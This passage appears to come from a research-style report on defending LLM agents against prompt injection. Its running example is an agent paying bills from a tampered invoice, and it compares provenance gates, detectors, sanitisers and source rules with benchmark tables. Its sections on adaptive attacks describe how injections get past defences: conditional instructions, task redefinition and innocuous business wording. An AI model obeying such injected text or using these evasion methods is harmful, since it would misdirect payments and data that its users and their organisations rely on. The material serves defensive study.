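| Proposed transfer | Everything above | {employee, accounts department, unknown sender} |

The company trusts the employee and the accounts department to order payments. But the transfer's label also includes the unknown sender, so a gate that allows only trusted sources will block the transfer.

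Under this rule, sources can be added to a label but never removed. If the model paraphrases the invoice, translates it or saves it as a note, the label still includes the unknown sender. A detector, by contrast, may recognise an instruction in the original email but miss it in a summary.

The rule also produces many false alarms. Nobody can see which parts of its input a model actually used, so Maloyan and Namiot count everything the model has read in the session as an influence on its next action. Once the agent has opened one stranger's email, the gate would also stop it from paying the electricity bill, even though the email had nothing to do with the bill. The company can avoid this by starting a fresh session for each bill, which clears the model's input. Or it can track individual values such as an account number, as the research systems CaMeL and ROPE do, which requires a more complicated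 design.

### A gate that enforces the labels

A label protects an agent only if something outside the model acts on it. Maloyan and Namiot designed a gate for always-on assistants such as OpenClaw and proved its guarantees under stated conditions.

The gate covers a closed list of actions. An action belongs on the list if its effect leaves the agent's own process, lasts beyond the session, or changes something that another party will later read. The list includes sending messages, contacting other computers, installing or running extensions, scheduling jobs, changing the agent's settings, and writing files outside a scratch area. A bank transfer made through a connected tool would count. The gate blocks any unlisted operation that changes something, so a forgotten entry blocks a legitimate action instead of letting a harmful one through.

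For an action on the list, the gate collects the sources of everything that influenced the action. If any item has no known source, the gate blocks the action. If the owner trusts all the sources, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, it needs the owner's approval, which is a strict form of endorsement.

An approval covers one exact action, once. The software computes a short code (a hash) from the kind of action, the material behind it, all its parameters, its target and the device involved. The owner approves that hash on a separate device, through a channel the model can't write to, and the approval expires after a set time. If the clerk approves a transfer of 1,200 euros and one digit of the account number then changes, the hash no longer matches. A second, identical transfer also fails, because the first one used up the approval. This kind of approval is much narrower than OpenClaw's existing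 check on system commands, which covers the command but not where its contents came from.

Maloyan and Namiot prove that every action the gate allows either rests on trusted sources alone or has a fresh approval for exactly that action. The proof needs seven conditions:

1. Every read and write of the material that the model can see passes through a checkpoint.
2. The software sets each label from an authenticated source, and the model can't edit it.
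3. The software can list everything that influenced an action, and refuses the action if it can't.
4. Approvals arrive only through the separate channel.
5. Nobody can forge an approval, and the software verifies who gave it.
6. A permanent record ensures that each approval works only once.
7. Two different actions never produce the same hash in practice.

The last four are familiar problems in cryptography and system design, but the first is hard. An extension that writes a file or contacts a server without passing a checkpoint bypasses the gate, so Maloyan and Namiot require a sandbox, an enclosure that blocks such actions. Their prototype implements five of the ten checkpoints in the design. It passes its 42 tests, and in a simulated run it blocks the attacker's "health check" job. But nobody has deployed the gate or tested it against an adaptive attacker.

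Even when all seven conditions hold, the theorem covers only the source of an action, not whether the action is a good idea. The gate will execute a mistaken request from the owner, or a hostile one that the owner approves without reading closely. Maloyan and Namiot expect some people to miss a wrong detail in a long approval message.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two applies similar reasoning to a whole agent instead of to single actions. It lists three properties:

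- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change things or communicate with the outside

An attack that steals data or money generally needs an agent that can read untrusted text, access something valuable and take actions. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these abilities in one session. If a task requires all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

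In Meta's examples, an agent with [A] and [C] can browse the web freely, but only in a sandbox without the user's logins. An agent with [A] and [B] can read strangers' mail and private files, but it can send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent with [B] and [C] reads mail only from trusted senders, so a stranger's injection never reaches the model. Another [BC] agent writes code and has access to a company's production systems, and a filter checks who wrote each piece of material before the agent may read it. People review the filter's mistakes and can release material it wrongly blocked.

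The rule draws on two earlier ideas. Willison warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* guides the developers of Google's browser when they write software that handles dangerous input. Chromium counts an input as untrustworthy if it comes from an untrustworthy source, has a complicated grammar, or both. By that standard, an email in plain English might be untrustworthy even if it comes from a friend. Meta's [BC] version keeps only the source test.

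Meta's original diagram labeled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule but objected to the label for [A] with [C], because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers every sensitive system, not only private ones, so an agent without [B] could change things only where it doesn't matter much, such as in a sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

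Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the rule now depends on developers reading [B] broadly. A developer who thinks [B] means only private data might let an agent that reads public comments post from the company's account, and believe the agent satisfies the rule. With the broad definition, the rule is simple to apply to payments. A company's bank account is a sensitive system and a transfer changes its state, so any agent that can pay on its own already has [B] and [C]. Under the Rule of Two, a bill-paying agent must therefore either give up [A] by reading only trusted sources or have someone supervise its payments.

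### A worked comparison

Neither approach is perfect in practice, so the choice also depends on how often each one fails. In a hypothetical example, a company's agent receives 200 hostile messages a month, and each would succeed 20% of the time without any defence. A sanitiser cuts the success rate to 1%. A source filter admits only 2 of the 200 messages but leaves their success rate at 20%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success that month is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, with the sanitiser and 1 − 0.8^2, or 36%, with the filter.

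| Defence | Hostile messages read | Success rate per message | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20% | Almost 100% | 40 |
| Sanitising | 200 | 1% | 87% | 2 |
| Source filter | 2 | 20% | 36% | 0.4 |
| Both | 2 | 1% | 2% | 0.02 |

The last row assumes that the sanitiser works as well on admitted messages as on the rest.

To find the break-even point, let *a* be the share of hostile messages that the filter admits, *q* the success rate without sanitising, and *s* the rate after it. Out of *n* messages, the filter leaves *an*, and the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − *q*)^(*an*). With the sanitiser, that chance is (1 − *s*)^*n*. The filter is better when the first is larger, which means

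*a* < ln(1 − *s*) / ln(1 − *q*)

When both rates are small, this is close to *aq* < *s*, meaning that the share admitted times the raw success rate must be below the success rate after sanitising. In the example, this approximation limits the share admitted to 5%, or 10 messages. The exact limit is 4.5%, or 9 hostile messages, at which point the filter would do no better than the sanitiser.

The condition can also be written as *a* < *s*/*q*, which means the filter is better when it misses a smaller share of the attacks that would otherwise have worked (*a*) than the sanitiser does (*s*/*q*). A sanitiser that cut the success rate to 0.1% would beat this filter, with an 18% chance of at least one successful attack compared with 36% for the filter.

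This ranking depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If all the messages shared one wording that worked either every time or never, the chance of at least one success would be 1% with the sanitiser and 20% with the filter, reversing the ranking. CAISI's repeated trials showed that real attempts fall somewhere between these extremes. The expected number of successes doesn't depend on independence, so *aq* < *s* still holds for average losses.

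The calculation also treats *a* and *s* as fixed, although an attacker will try to raise both. Raising *s* takes better wording, which a patient attacker can develop by trial and error. Raising *a* means getting text into an admitted channel, for example by stealing a supplier's password. That is usually harder, which is the best theoretical reason to prefer a source filter. This advantage disappears if the filter trusts a channel that strangers can easily write to, such as the reference field of a bank transfer. The calculation also leaves out utility, which a strict filter lowers.

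### Where labels fail

Every guarantee above assumes that the initial labels are correct. When a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the union rule carries the user's trusted label to everything that follows. Missing labels are just as dangerous if the software treats unlabeled material as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES, a labelling system from Microsoft researchers, does this. Maloyan and Namiot treat unlabeled material as untrusted, so a missing label causes a delay rather than a theft.

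Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads an email and, if it is a meeting request, adds the meeting to the user's calendar. A strict gate would block the action the user wanted. A designer can instead let strangers cause small, reversible actions without approval and require the user's approval for the rest, so that the user doesn't have to approve every meeting. This approach works better for calendars than for bank accounts.

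Text can also influence an agent's actions in ways that the labels on values don't record. Suppose the agent chooses one of two genuine suppliers because of a remark in a stranger's email. The chosen supplier's account number comes from the company's own records, so a gate that checks only the number's label will allow the payment, even though the stranger determined who got paid. Secrets can leak in a similar way. If the agent opens a certain web page only when the bank balance is above some amount, whoever runs the page can infer from a visit that the balance is above that amount, without receiving the figure. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in their own system. Counting everything the model has read as an influence, as Maloyan and Namiot do, covers the supplier example but brings back the false alarms.

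Gates on actions also do not protect the agent's answers. A poisoned document can still cause the agent to write a misleading summary, and an employee may then make the harmful payment by hand.

### Genuine senders without authority

A correctly labelled message from a genuine source can still make a claim that its sender has no authority to make. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, studied this with agents that choose between two software packages. One package's description contained a false statement about its rival, for instance that the rival's developers had stopped work on it. The publisher used its own account and gave the agent no instructions. In one pair, the rival had been updated fourteen months more recently and had 69 times as many weekly downloads, but the agent still installed the attacker's package because its description called it the rival's successor.

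The false sentence determined the model's choice in all 72 cases of the main test. Adding a valid signature to the package reduced that only to 69. In half of the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the false sentence, although the signature proved nothing about the rival. In a version where other models had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's package, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43 of 72 cases.

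Louck and colleagues read twelve published defences closely and concluded that none would distinguish such a sentence from ordinary marketing. A check on origin passes it because the publisher is legitimate. A check for hidden commands finds none. A check on whether the action serves the user also passes, because the user asked for a package. Telling the model that each description was only its publisher's opinion did not reduce the attack's success rate, which stayed at 72 out of 72.

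One proposal is to check a speaker's standing, meaning whether it is entitled to make claims about a given subject. A publisher may describe its own package, but it may make claims about someone else's only if the platform has given it that role. The platform already knows who published each description, so it can compare the speaker with the subject. It doesn't have to establish whether the claim is true, which would often be impossible.

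In tests by Louck and colleagues, a language model read the descriptions and picked out claims about competitors. It flagged 6 of 645 pairs of honest descriptions (0.9%). When the software deleted the offending sentence and let the agent choose again, 130 of 131 previously successful attacks failed, and none of 348 honest choices changed. On thirteen other models, removing the sentence reduced the attack's success rate from 50.7% of decisions to 10.3%. An attacker who knew about the check could get most of 30 reworded templates past it, but the ones the researchers then ran changed only 1.7% of decisions. The researchers built the test cases themselves from 24 pairs of packages, and they tested software choices, not payments.

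For the bill-paying agent, a check on standing would stop the cleaning contractor's signed message about the landlord's bank details. But it would pass a message from a thief who controls the contractor's mailbox and changes the contractor's own bank details, because the message comes from the contractor's address and concerns the contractor's own account.

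## Controlled experiments on sanitising and detecting hostile text

Defences that inspect text perform very differently in experiments depending on whether the attacks are fixed in advance or adapted to the defence. Given the fake cleaning invoice, with its faint passage addressed to the agent, a defence can mark the whole invoice as untrusted, rely on a model trained to ignore such passages, classify the invoice as hostile, or delete the passage and keep the rest.

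### How each method treats the invoice

The first method is spotlighting. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three versions, which put delimiters around the untrusted text, insert a marker throughout it, or encode it. In the standing instructions, the developer tells the model to treat text in that form only as data. In the version Google tested for its Gemini models, software inserts a special token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this works mainly by breaking up the wording that would trigger the model, so it would probably work poorly against attacks in some languages. Sandwiching, a simpler related method, repeats the employee's request after the invoice.

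GitHub Next's *Canary*, a June 2026 report on a detector from GitHub's research group, recommends such marks and warnings as a baseline but not as a security boundary, because a long input can weaken their effect and more persuasive text can override them.

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two defenses that change the model, StruQ and SecAlign. Both separate the instruction from the data with special tokens. Software deletes those tokens from incoming text, so an attacker can't use them in an invoice to fake the end of the data section. StruQ then trains the model on examples with and without injections, where the correct answer always follows the real instruction. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that does the user's task over the one that obeys the injection.

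Detectors such as PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's are small language models trained on harmless texts and known attacks. When an employee asks an agent to process an invoice, these detectors give the invoice a score, and the system blocks it if the score passes a threshold. Other detectors test how a model behaves when it reads the invoice. DataSentinel uses a model deliberately made easy to hijack, instructs it to repeat a secret word while ignoring the invoice, and treats the invoice as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with the employee's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent still tries to make the same transfer, the instruction must have come from the invoice.

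The last method removes the injected passage and lets the agent carry on. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has an ordinary language model check a text for injections and copy out any it finds. Software then deletes those words from the text, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes DataFilter as reading the user's request together with the outside text and removing whatever looks injected. An older idea is to have a model paraphrase everything, but *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) reports optimised attacks that got past paraphrasing too.

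### Results against fixed attacks

Shi and colleagues compared several of these methods on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They tried four stock wordings for each attacker goal and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

| Defence | False alarms | Missed injections | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| Delimiters | – | – | 67.5% | 51.5% |
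| Repeating the request | – | – | 76.4% | 29.9% |
| Protect AI's detector | 28.4% | 22.0% | 29.7% | 18.9% |
| DataSentinel | 0.1% | 48.8% | 46.4% | 38.6% |
| MELON | – | – | 58.6% | 3.2% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 76.4% | 0.1% |

PromptArmor performs by far the best, and utility rises because removing the injection lets the agent finish its task. Attacks succeeded more than half the time when GPT-4.1 was the agent, but the same model missed only about one in 800 injections when its sole task was to detect them. That is a good argument for a separate inspection step, though the step needs a capable model. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, missed 27% of injections, or 16% when it reasoned before answering. The 0.6-billion-parameter version flagged 63% of clean texts without reasoning and missed 76% of injections with it.

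DataFilter did less well in the comparison by Copty and colleagues, protecting the agent in 78% of cases. Their own sanitiser, which also receives a profile of the agent's purpose, protected it in 85% with similar utility. If the 85% rate held for invoices, about one hostile invoice in seven would still get through.

Canary uses three inexpensive models from different companies to screen text before it reaches the agent. Each model may answer only "harmful" or "harmless", two matching answers decide, and an unclear result blocks the text. In June 2026 GitHub Next tested it on 295 harmful and 295 harmless inputs. Most were changes to software packages, but 95 of each kind came from conversations with and without injections. The best trio missed 4 harmful inputs and a single stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, missed 3, both without false alarms. These error rates are low, but the inputs were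 fixed in advance, so the test did not include attackers rewording their text to get past the three models.

### What false alarms cost

Even a small false alarm rate per text adds up, because an agent reads many texts. Shi and colleagues counted false alarms per tool result. If a task involves ten results and the errors are independent, a detector with a 0.56% rate interrupts about 5% of tasks, and Protect AI's detector, with a 28.4% rate, interrupts 96%. This is consistent with the low utility of Protect AI's detector in the table.

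Staff also have to deal with the alarms. Suppose 10,000 ordinary messages and 200 hostile ones reach a company in a month. At the rates in the table, Protect AI's detector would catch 156 attacks and raise 2,841 false alarms, so about 5% of its alarms would be real. PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 would catch nearly all 200 and raise 56 false alarms. Canary raised no false alarms on 295 harmless inputs, but at the 95% confidence level its true rate could be as high as 1%, or 100 false alarms a month at this company.

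Whether an alert is a false alarm depends on the agent's job. Copty and colleagues point out that an agent for security analysts may have to read injections for its work. PIGuard's developers built a set of harmless prompts full of words common in attacks, to measure how often a detector flags text for its vocabulary alone. In one benchmark experiment, Protect AI's detector wrongly flagged the secret that the attacker was trying to steal as an attack and blanked it out.

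Developers can hide this problem by reporting only a score called AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks hostile texts above clean ones. A detector with a perfect AUC of 1.00 can still fail if its threshold is set badly. Jia and colleagues found this failure in Attention Tracker, which looks for shifts in the model's attention from the user's instruction to the injected one. On a set of multiple-choice questions, it missed 69% of injections despite an AUC of 1.00. The 2024 version of PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on a set of seven language tasks but flagged 89% of the clean texts.

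### Jia and colleagues retest StruQ and SecAlign

The StruQ and SecAlign papers reported almost no successful attacks and no loss of quality. Jia and colleagues attribute both claims to the papers' test methods. The attacks mostly used one injected command, which asked the model to print a fixed phrase. The quality tests compared the models' answers with those of a much older model, and the defended and undefended versions beat it equally often.

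Jia and colleagues repeated the tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, so the numbers are dated, but the method still matters. StruQ's version gave a better answer than the original Llama model 21.6% of the time, and SecAlign's did so 36.4% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. Accuracy on the seven language tasks fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign.

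The attacks swapped tokens in the injected text one at a time, keeping whichever swap made the attacker's desired answer more probable, which requires access to the model's weights. They were also adapted to the defence. Because the software deletes the special separating tokens, the attacker looks for ordinary tokens that the model represents in nearly the same way and uses those instead.

| Share of attacks that worked | StruQ | SecAlign |
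|---|---|---|
| Stock wording, language tasks | 3% | 6% |
| Optimised, language tasks | 80% | 24% |
| Optimised and adapted, language tasks | 100% | 46% |
| Stock wording, multiple choice | 10% | 14% |
| Optimised, multiple choice | 88% | 72% |
| Optimised and adapted, multiple choice | 100% | 88% |

The optimised attacks ran on only 50 and 25 cases, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the gap between the first row and the third is far too large to be due to chance. SecAlign resisted better than StruQ. Attention Tracker also failed to detect an attack that minimised its warning score while still steering the model in 66% to 100% of cases, depending on the test set and how much of the text the attacker could change.

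None of these tests involved an agent with tools, and a thief seldom has the weights of the model that reads his invoice.

### The Attacker Moves Second

The larger test, in October 2025, removed both limits. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection: spotlighting, sandwiching, StruQ, Meta SecAlign (a later, larger SecAlign), four detectors (Protect AI's, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor), DataSentinel, and MELON. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop users from extracting harmful answers.

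In every attack, the attacker repeatedly wrote candidate texts, scored how far each one got against the defended system, and based new ones on the best. Against the AgentDojo defences, one language model wrote the candidates in batches of eight, using the agent's earlier responses as feedback, and a second model scored them from 1 to 10. Where there was a detector, the attacker also saw its confidence score. The search stopped after 800 tries. For defences without tools, the researchers instead trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success. They also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

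The attacks beat spotlighting and sandwiching more than 95% of the time, Meta SecAlign 96% of the time, and StruQ in every case tested. They beat three of the four detectors at least 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Against MELON, the search reached a 76% success rate on one model without knowledge of the defence, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked. The successful attacks made the injected instruction conditional, so that it did nothing when the agent was only summarising. Against DataSentinel, the attacking model learned to redefine the user's task instead of replacing it, and DataSentinel's easily fooled model did not detect the attack.

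Many of the winning texts presented the attacker's goal as a routine step that the user's task required, such as a record that company policy called for. They read like ordinary business mail, which helps explain why the detectors missed them.

The "above 90%" figure doesn't hold for every model, however. The next table gives Nasr and colleagues' results for two models from 2025. "Fixed" is the success rate of a stock AgentDojo attack, and "adaptive" is the success rate of the search. Utility is measured without an attack.

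| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: utility | Fixed | Adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: utility | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 76% | 0% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 75% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 42% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 54% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 77% | 0% | 75% |
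| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 61% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 66% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47% without reducing utility. PIGuard was about as effective but stopped the agent from completing a quarter of its legitimate tasks. The newer version of PromptGuard hardly changed the results on either model. The 2024 version had blocked nearly everything in Jia and colleagues' tests, and the update seems to have fixed the false alarms by letting most attacks through.

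Some defences also slowed the attacker down. The search needed a median of 14 tries to beat the undefended Llama 3.3 70B and 37 to beat Meta SecAlign, the same model with extra training, though sending 37 emails would not be hard for a thief. Utility on AgentDojo rose from 57% to 73%, so the loss of quality that Jia and colleagues measured isn't inevitable.

The human competitors and the search software attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the software succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the software had one run. The best individual succeeded in 75%.

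These figures may not apply directly to payments, because Nasr and colleagues left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic for agents of the time. Their attacker could also see the agent's responses and sometimes the detector's score, while a thief who emails an invoice may learn only whether the money arrived. But a thief can install the same commercial detector and practise on it, which makes off-the-shelf products easier targets than this limited feedback suggests.

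### Why fixed attack sets had been so flattering

A fixed test set contains attacks written before the defence existed, usually against older models. The defence's developers know the set, and many train on similar attacks, so a detector can score well by recognising familiar phrases. The test does not measure how well the detector works when the wording changes, and rewording is an attacker's first response to a blocked message.

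The GPT-5 Mini column shows a second problem. The stock attack never succeeded against that model, even with no defence, so any defence would have scored a perfect 0%, including one that did nothing. As models improve, more of the old attacks fail in this way, which makes it harder to tell a good defence from a useless one using an old benchmark.

A test with an adaptive attacker can mislead too if the attacker is weak. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, show how much the attacker's training matters. They trained a small language model to write injections against Meta SecAlign's 8-billion-parameter version, letting it see only the defended model's answers. At first almost every attempt fails, so the attacking model has next to nothing to learn from and soon settles into repeating itself. The researchers made two changes. They rewarded variety whenever the attempts became too similar,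 and they gave extra weight to the rare successes. In a batch where a share *r* of attempts succeeds, each success counts

1 + (*g* − 1) × (*t* − *r*) / *t*

times as much as usual, as long as *r* is below a threshold *t*. With *g* set to 5, a success counts almost five times when successes are very rare, and the bonus shrinks to nothing as *r* approaches *t*.

An attacker trained in the ordinary way succeeded 5% of the time across 13 sets of questions and documents, which on its own would have made the defence look strong. Rewarding variety alone raised the success rate to 57%, and combining it with the other change raised it to 87%. With ten attempts per document, the attacker almost always succeeded, even though it had trained on only 100 examples from one of the 13 sets.

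Yin and colleagues then applied the method to seven other defences, including PromptArmor, DataFilter, PIGuard, PromptGuard and DataSentinel, all protecting a small Qwen3 model. None both stopped the attacker and kept the model useful. The defences that preserved utility were easy to beat, and the more robust ones also blocked harmless text.

They also tested agents without an added defence. On AgentDojo, stock attacks succeeded against GPT-5-nano at most 2% of the time, while the trained attacker succeeded 24% of the time. When they added examples from a second, more varied benchmark to the attacker's training, its success rate rose to 52%, or 75% within ten attempts.

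### Results that have held up so far

PromptArmor's developers tested it against an adaptive attacker, using software that generated new attack templates and improved them with feedback from the defended agent. The best five templates succeeded in 0.34% of cases, against 37% with PromptArmor switched off. Templates tuned on an undefended agent had succeeded 70% of the time there, so adapting the attacks to PromptArmor made them about half as effective without getting them past it. Either PromptArmor is hard to evade or the search was poor. The results from PISmith suggest the search was poor, but they come from a much smaller protected model and from question answering, not from agents. Nasr and colleagues did not include PromptArmor among the twelve defences they tested. It is still unknown how PromptArmor would perform with a strong inspecting model against a well-trained attacker.

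The best 2026 result against adaptive attacks comes from a system that leaves the text mostly unchanged. *APEX* (2026) describes a defence that works out from the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted, which actions the task permits and where each value in them may come from. For the cleaning bill, it might permit only one transfer, to the account in the supplier's record. APEX also replaces some pieces of untrusted text with random tokens. If one of these tokens later appears as the payee, this shows that the agent took the payee from text it should not have used.

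In its developers' tests, attacks on APEX never succeeded on five of six benchmarks and succeeded 0.56% of the time on the sixth. Adaptive attacks on three kinds of tools all failed. No independent researchers have reported trying to break it. Its guarantee assumes that a model has translated the user's request into the right permissions, and it doesn't cover harm that those permissions allow. For example, if the user asks the agent to answer an email using the thread, an attacker who wrote part of the thread can influence the answer.

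### Restricted data types

Software can cut a payment reference down to an invoice number without judging the rest of the text. The strictest form of sanitising extends this to the whole invoice and keeps only values of a few fixed types, such as a number, a date, or a choice from a list. One model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and fills in a form:

- supplier: one of the names in the company's records
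- invoice number: eight digits
- amount: a number up to a fixed limit
- due date: a date

In type-directed privilege separation, one model reads an invoice and fills in a form. Ordinary software checks each field and rejects any value that isn't of the allowed type. A second model, which can order payments, receives the form but not the invoice.

The form has no field for the faint passage. The passage may completely fool the first model, but that model can then do no worse than fill in the form wrongly. A yes-or-no field carries one bit of information and a choice among 300 suppliers carries about eight, which is too little to hold an instruction. A designer can therefore find the worst case by checking the values the form allows, without guessing how clever the attacker will be. Canary's voters work on the same principle, because a hostile text can at worst change a vote from "harmful"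 to "harmless".

How much protection this gives depends on the choice of types. An account number is a valid number, so a form with a field for it would pass the thief's account to the payment. The form above has no such field, so the software has to look the account up in the supplier's record, as in Microsoft's design. A long free-text "notes" field would remove the protection, because an injection fits into it easily.

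Many tasks require the original text. An agent that receives only a form with four fields can't summarise a complaint, draft a reply to it or compare two contracts. It can sort a stranger's bug report by product and urgency, but it needs the description to fix the bug. A form also doesn't help with an open-ended request such as "do what the landlord's email asks", because nobody knows in advance which fields the email will need. Even a meeting invitation has free text in its title and place, as well as a time. The software can sometimes show such text to the employee without passing it through the model that has the tools, but then the employee has to do that part of the work.

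The method suits bill-paying much better than most office work because a payment consists almost entirely of values with a fixed format. The exceptions are new suppliers and changed bank details, which still need endorsement.

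## Controlled experiments on restricting text by source

An invoice form can omit the account number field only if ordinary software already has the correct number. Often it doesn't, and the agent has to find the number in something it reads, such as an email from a person the user has named. ROPE, which Ma and colleagues built, checks where such values came from. The agent still reads everything, including hostile text, but only certain sources may supply the payee of a transfer, the recipient of an email or the name of a repository to delete.

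### How ROPE checks a payment

ROPE accepts sensitive values from three kinds of source, called trust anchors:

- T1: the user's request, and identity details that the platform holds, such as the user's own email address
- T2: material from an authenticated source that the request names, such as an email whose verified sender is Alice
- T3: protected fields in the user's own records, such as the platform's log of past orders

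For a company paying its bills, the check works like this:

1. Before any task, a model reads the tool descriptions and lists every tool that changes something, along with the parameters through which an attacker could do harm. Each parameter gets a default rule. For the payee of a transfer, the default accepts T1 and T2. People review the list, which then stays fixed.
2. When the employee makes a request, a second model, the router, reads the request, the list and some trusted account details. It notes which sources the request names and changes any default that doesn't suit the task. If the employee asks for a payment to a supplier's usual account, the router can choose the rule that accepts T1 and T3. The router never sees an email or an invoice, so an injection can't influence it.
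3. As the agent works, a program called the origin labeler files each piece of tool output under an anchor, or under none. It goes by the tool that produced the output and the platform's stamp, such as a verified sender, and ignores the wording.
4. When the agent proposes the transfer, ordinary software looks for the payee's account number in the texts that the rule accepts. If the number isn't there, the software blocks the transfer.

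In symbols, let *A*(*m*) be the anchors that rule *m* accepts, and *C_t*(*a*) the texts filed under anchor *a* by step *t*. The rule then admits these values:

Adm_t(*m*) = { *v* : *v* occurs whole in some *c* ∈ *C_t*(*a*), with *a* ∈ *A*(*m*) }

"Whole" means no letter, digit or joining character extends the value on either side, so a trusted email that mentions notevil.com doesn't admit evil.com.

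ROPE's labeler can give different trust labels to different fields in a single tool's output. In an order history, it labels the product number as trusted because it belongs to the user's own data, and the product description as untrusted because the seller wrote it. Payment references need the same field-by-field treatment. A file or web page usually has no such divisions, so ROPE treats all of it as untrusted, even if the user named the file.

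Summarizing a text doesn't make it trusted either. The labeler classifies each text once, when it arrives, and nothing the agent writes afterwards changes the label. If the agent copies a thief's account number into its own notes, the number still has to match a trusted original. The drawback is that a correct value also fails to match if the agent rewords it.

Ma and colleagues prove that no value found only in text an attacker can write will reach a parameter guarded in this way, and that rewording the hostile text doesn't change the decision on any given value. The proofs assume that the platform's stamps are accurate and that the list of harmful parameters is complete. The records must also stay uncontaminated, so a tool that writes to a trusted field needs a rule at least as strict as any rule that later relies on that field.

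These guarantees cover where a value appears but not why the agent chose it, so an attacker can still influence which trusted supplier the agent picks or send messages from a supplier's hijacked mailbox.

### Results on AgentDyn

AgentDyn is a 2026 benchmark with 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases, set in GitHub, online shopping and daily life. The tasks often require the agent to change its plan after reading something. In 22 tasks, the user states the action and every detail. In 30, the agent has to look up a detail, and in the other 8, the user doesn't even specify the action, as in "do what this email asks".

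Ma and colleagues compared ROPE with eleven other defences. The table gives most of their results for two of the four agent models, GPT-4o-mini (2024) and Qwen3-235B (2025). The utility figures come from runs without an attack, and the attacks use the same stock wording.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: utility | Attack success | Qwen3-235B: utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% | 65.0% | 61.8% |
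| Repeating the request | 50.0% | 32.9% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| Spotlighting | 36.7% | 46.8% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 45.0% | 33.7% | 61.7% | 46.2% |
| Protect AI | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| PIGuard | 16.7% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| MELON | 11.7% | 2.8% | 11.7% | 2.6% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 14.6% | 10.0% | 17.1% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.2% | 31.7% | 7.1% |
| PFI | 15.0% | 3.4% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
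| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% | 45.0% | 0.2% |

DRIFT predicts the steps a request should require and uses a language model to evaluate any departures from them. In PFI, the model that plans the actions receives placeholders instead of untrusted content.

The text-based defences either left at least a quarter of the attacks working on these two models or made the agent nearly useless. ROPE avoided both problems, but the agent completed fewer of the 60 tasks: 22 instead of 28 with GPT-4o-mini, and 27 instead of 39 with Qwen3-235B. The paper's headline claim that ROPE keeps "up to 84%" of an undefended agent's utility is based on GPT-4o, which had the highest share of the four models. The other three kept between 59% and 79%.

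ROPE's lead over DRIFT also varies. It was 11 tasks with GPT-4o-mini but only 2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One further experiment isolates the effect of the source rules. Ma and colleagues kept the rest of ROPE and swapped the router for fixed policies, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Sources that may supply sensitive values | Utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request only | 18.3% | 0.0% |
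| The fixed default rules | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Rules fitted to each request (ROPE) | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Anything the agent has read | 35.0% | 30.6% |

Replacing a rule that allowed text from "anything the agent has read" with rules fitted to each request stopped nearly all the successful attacks without reducing utility. Allowing only text from the request itself then stopped the last 0.3% but halved utility. Most of the lost utility therefore came from refusing sources the user had meant to rely on.

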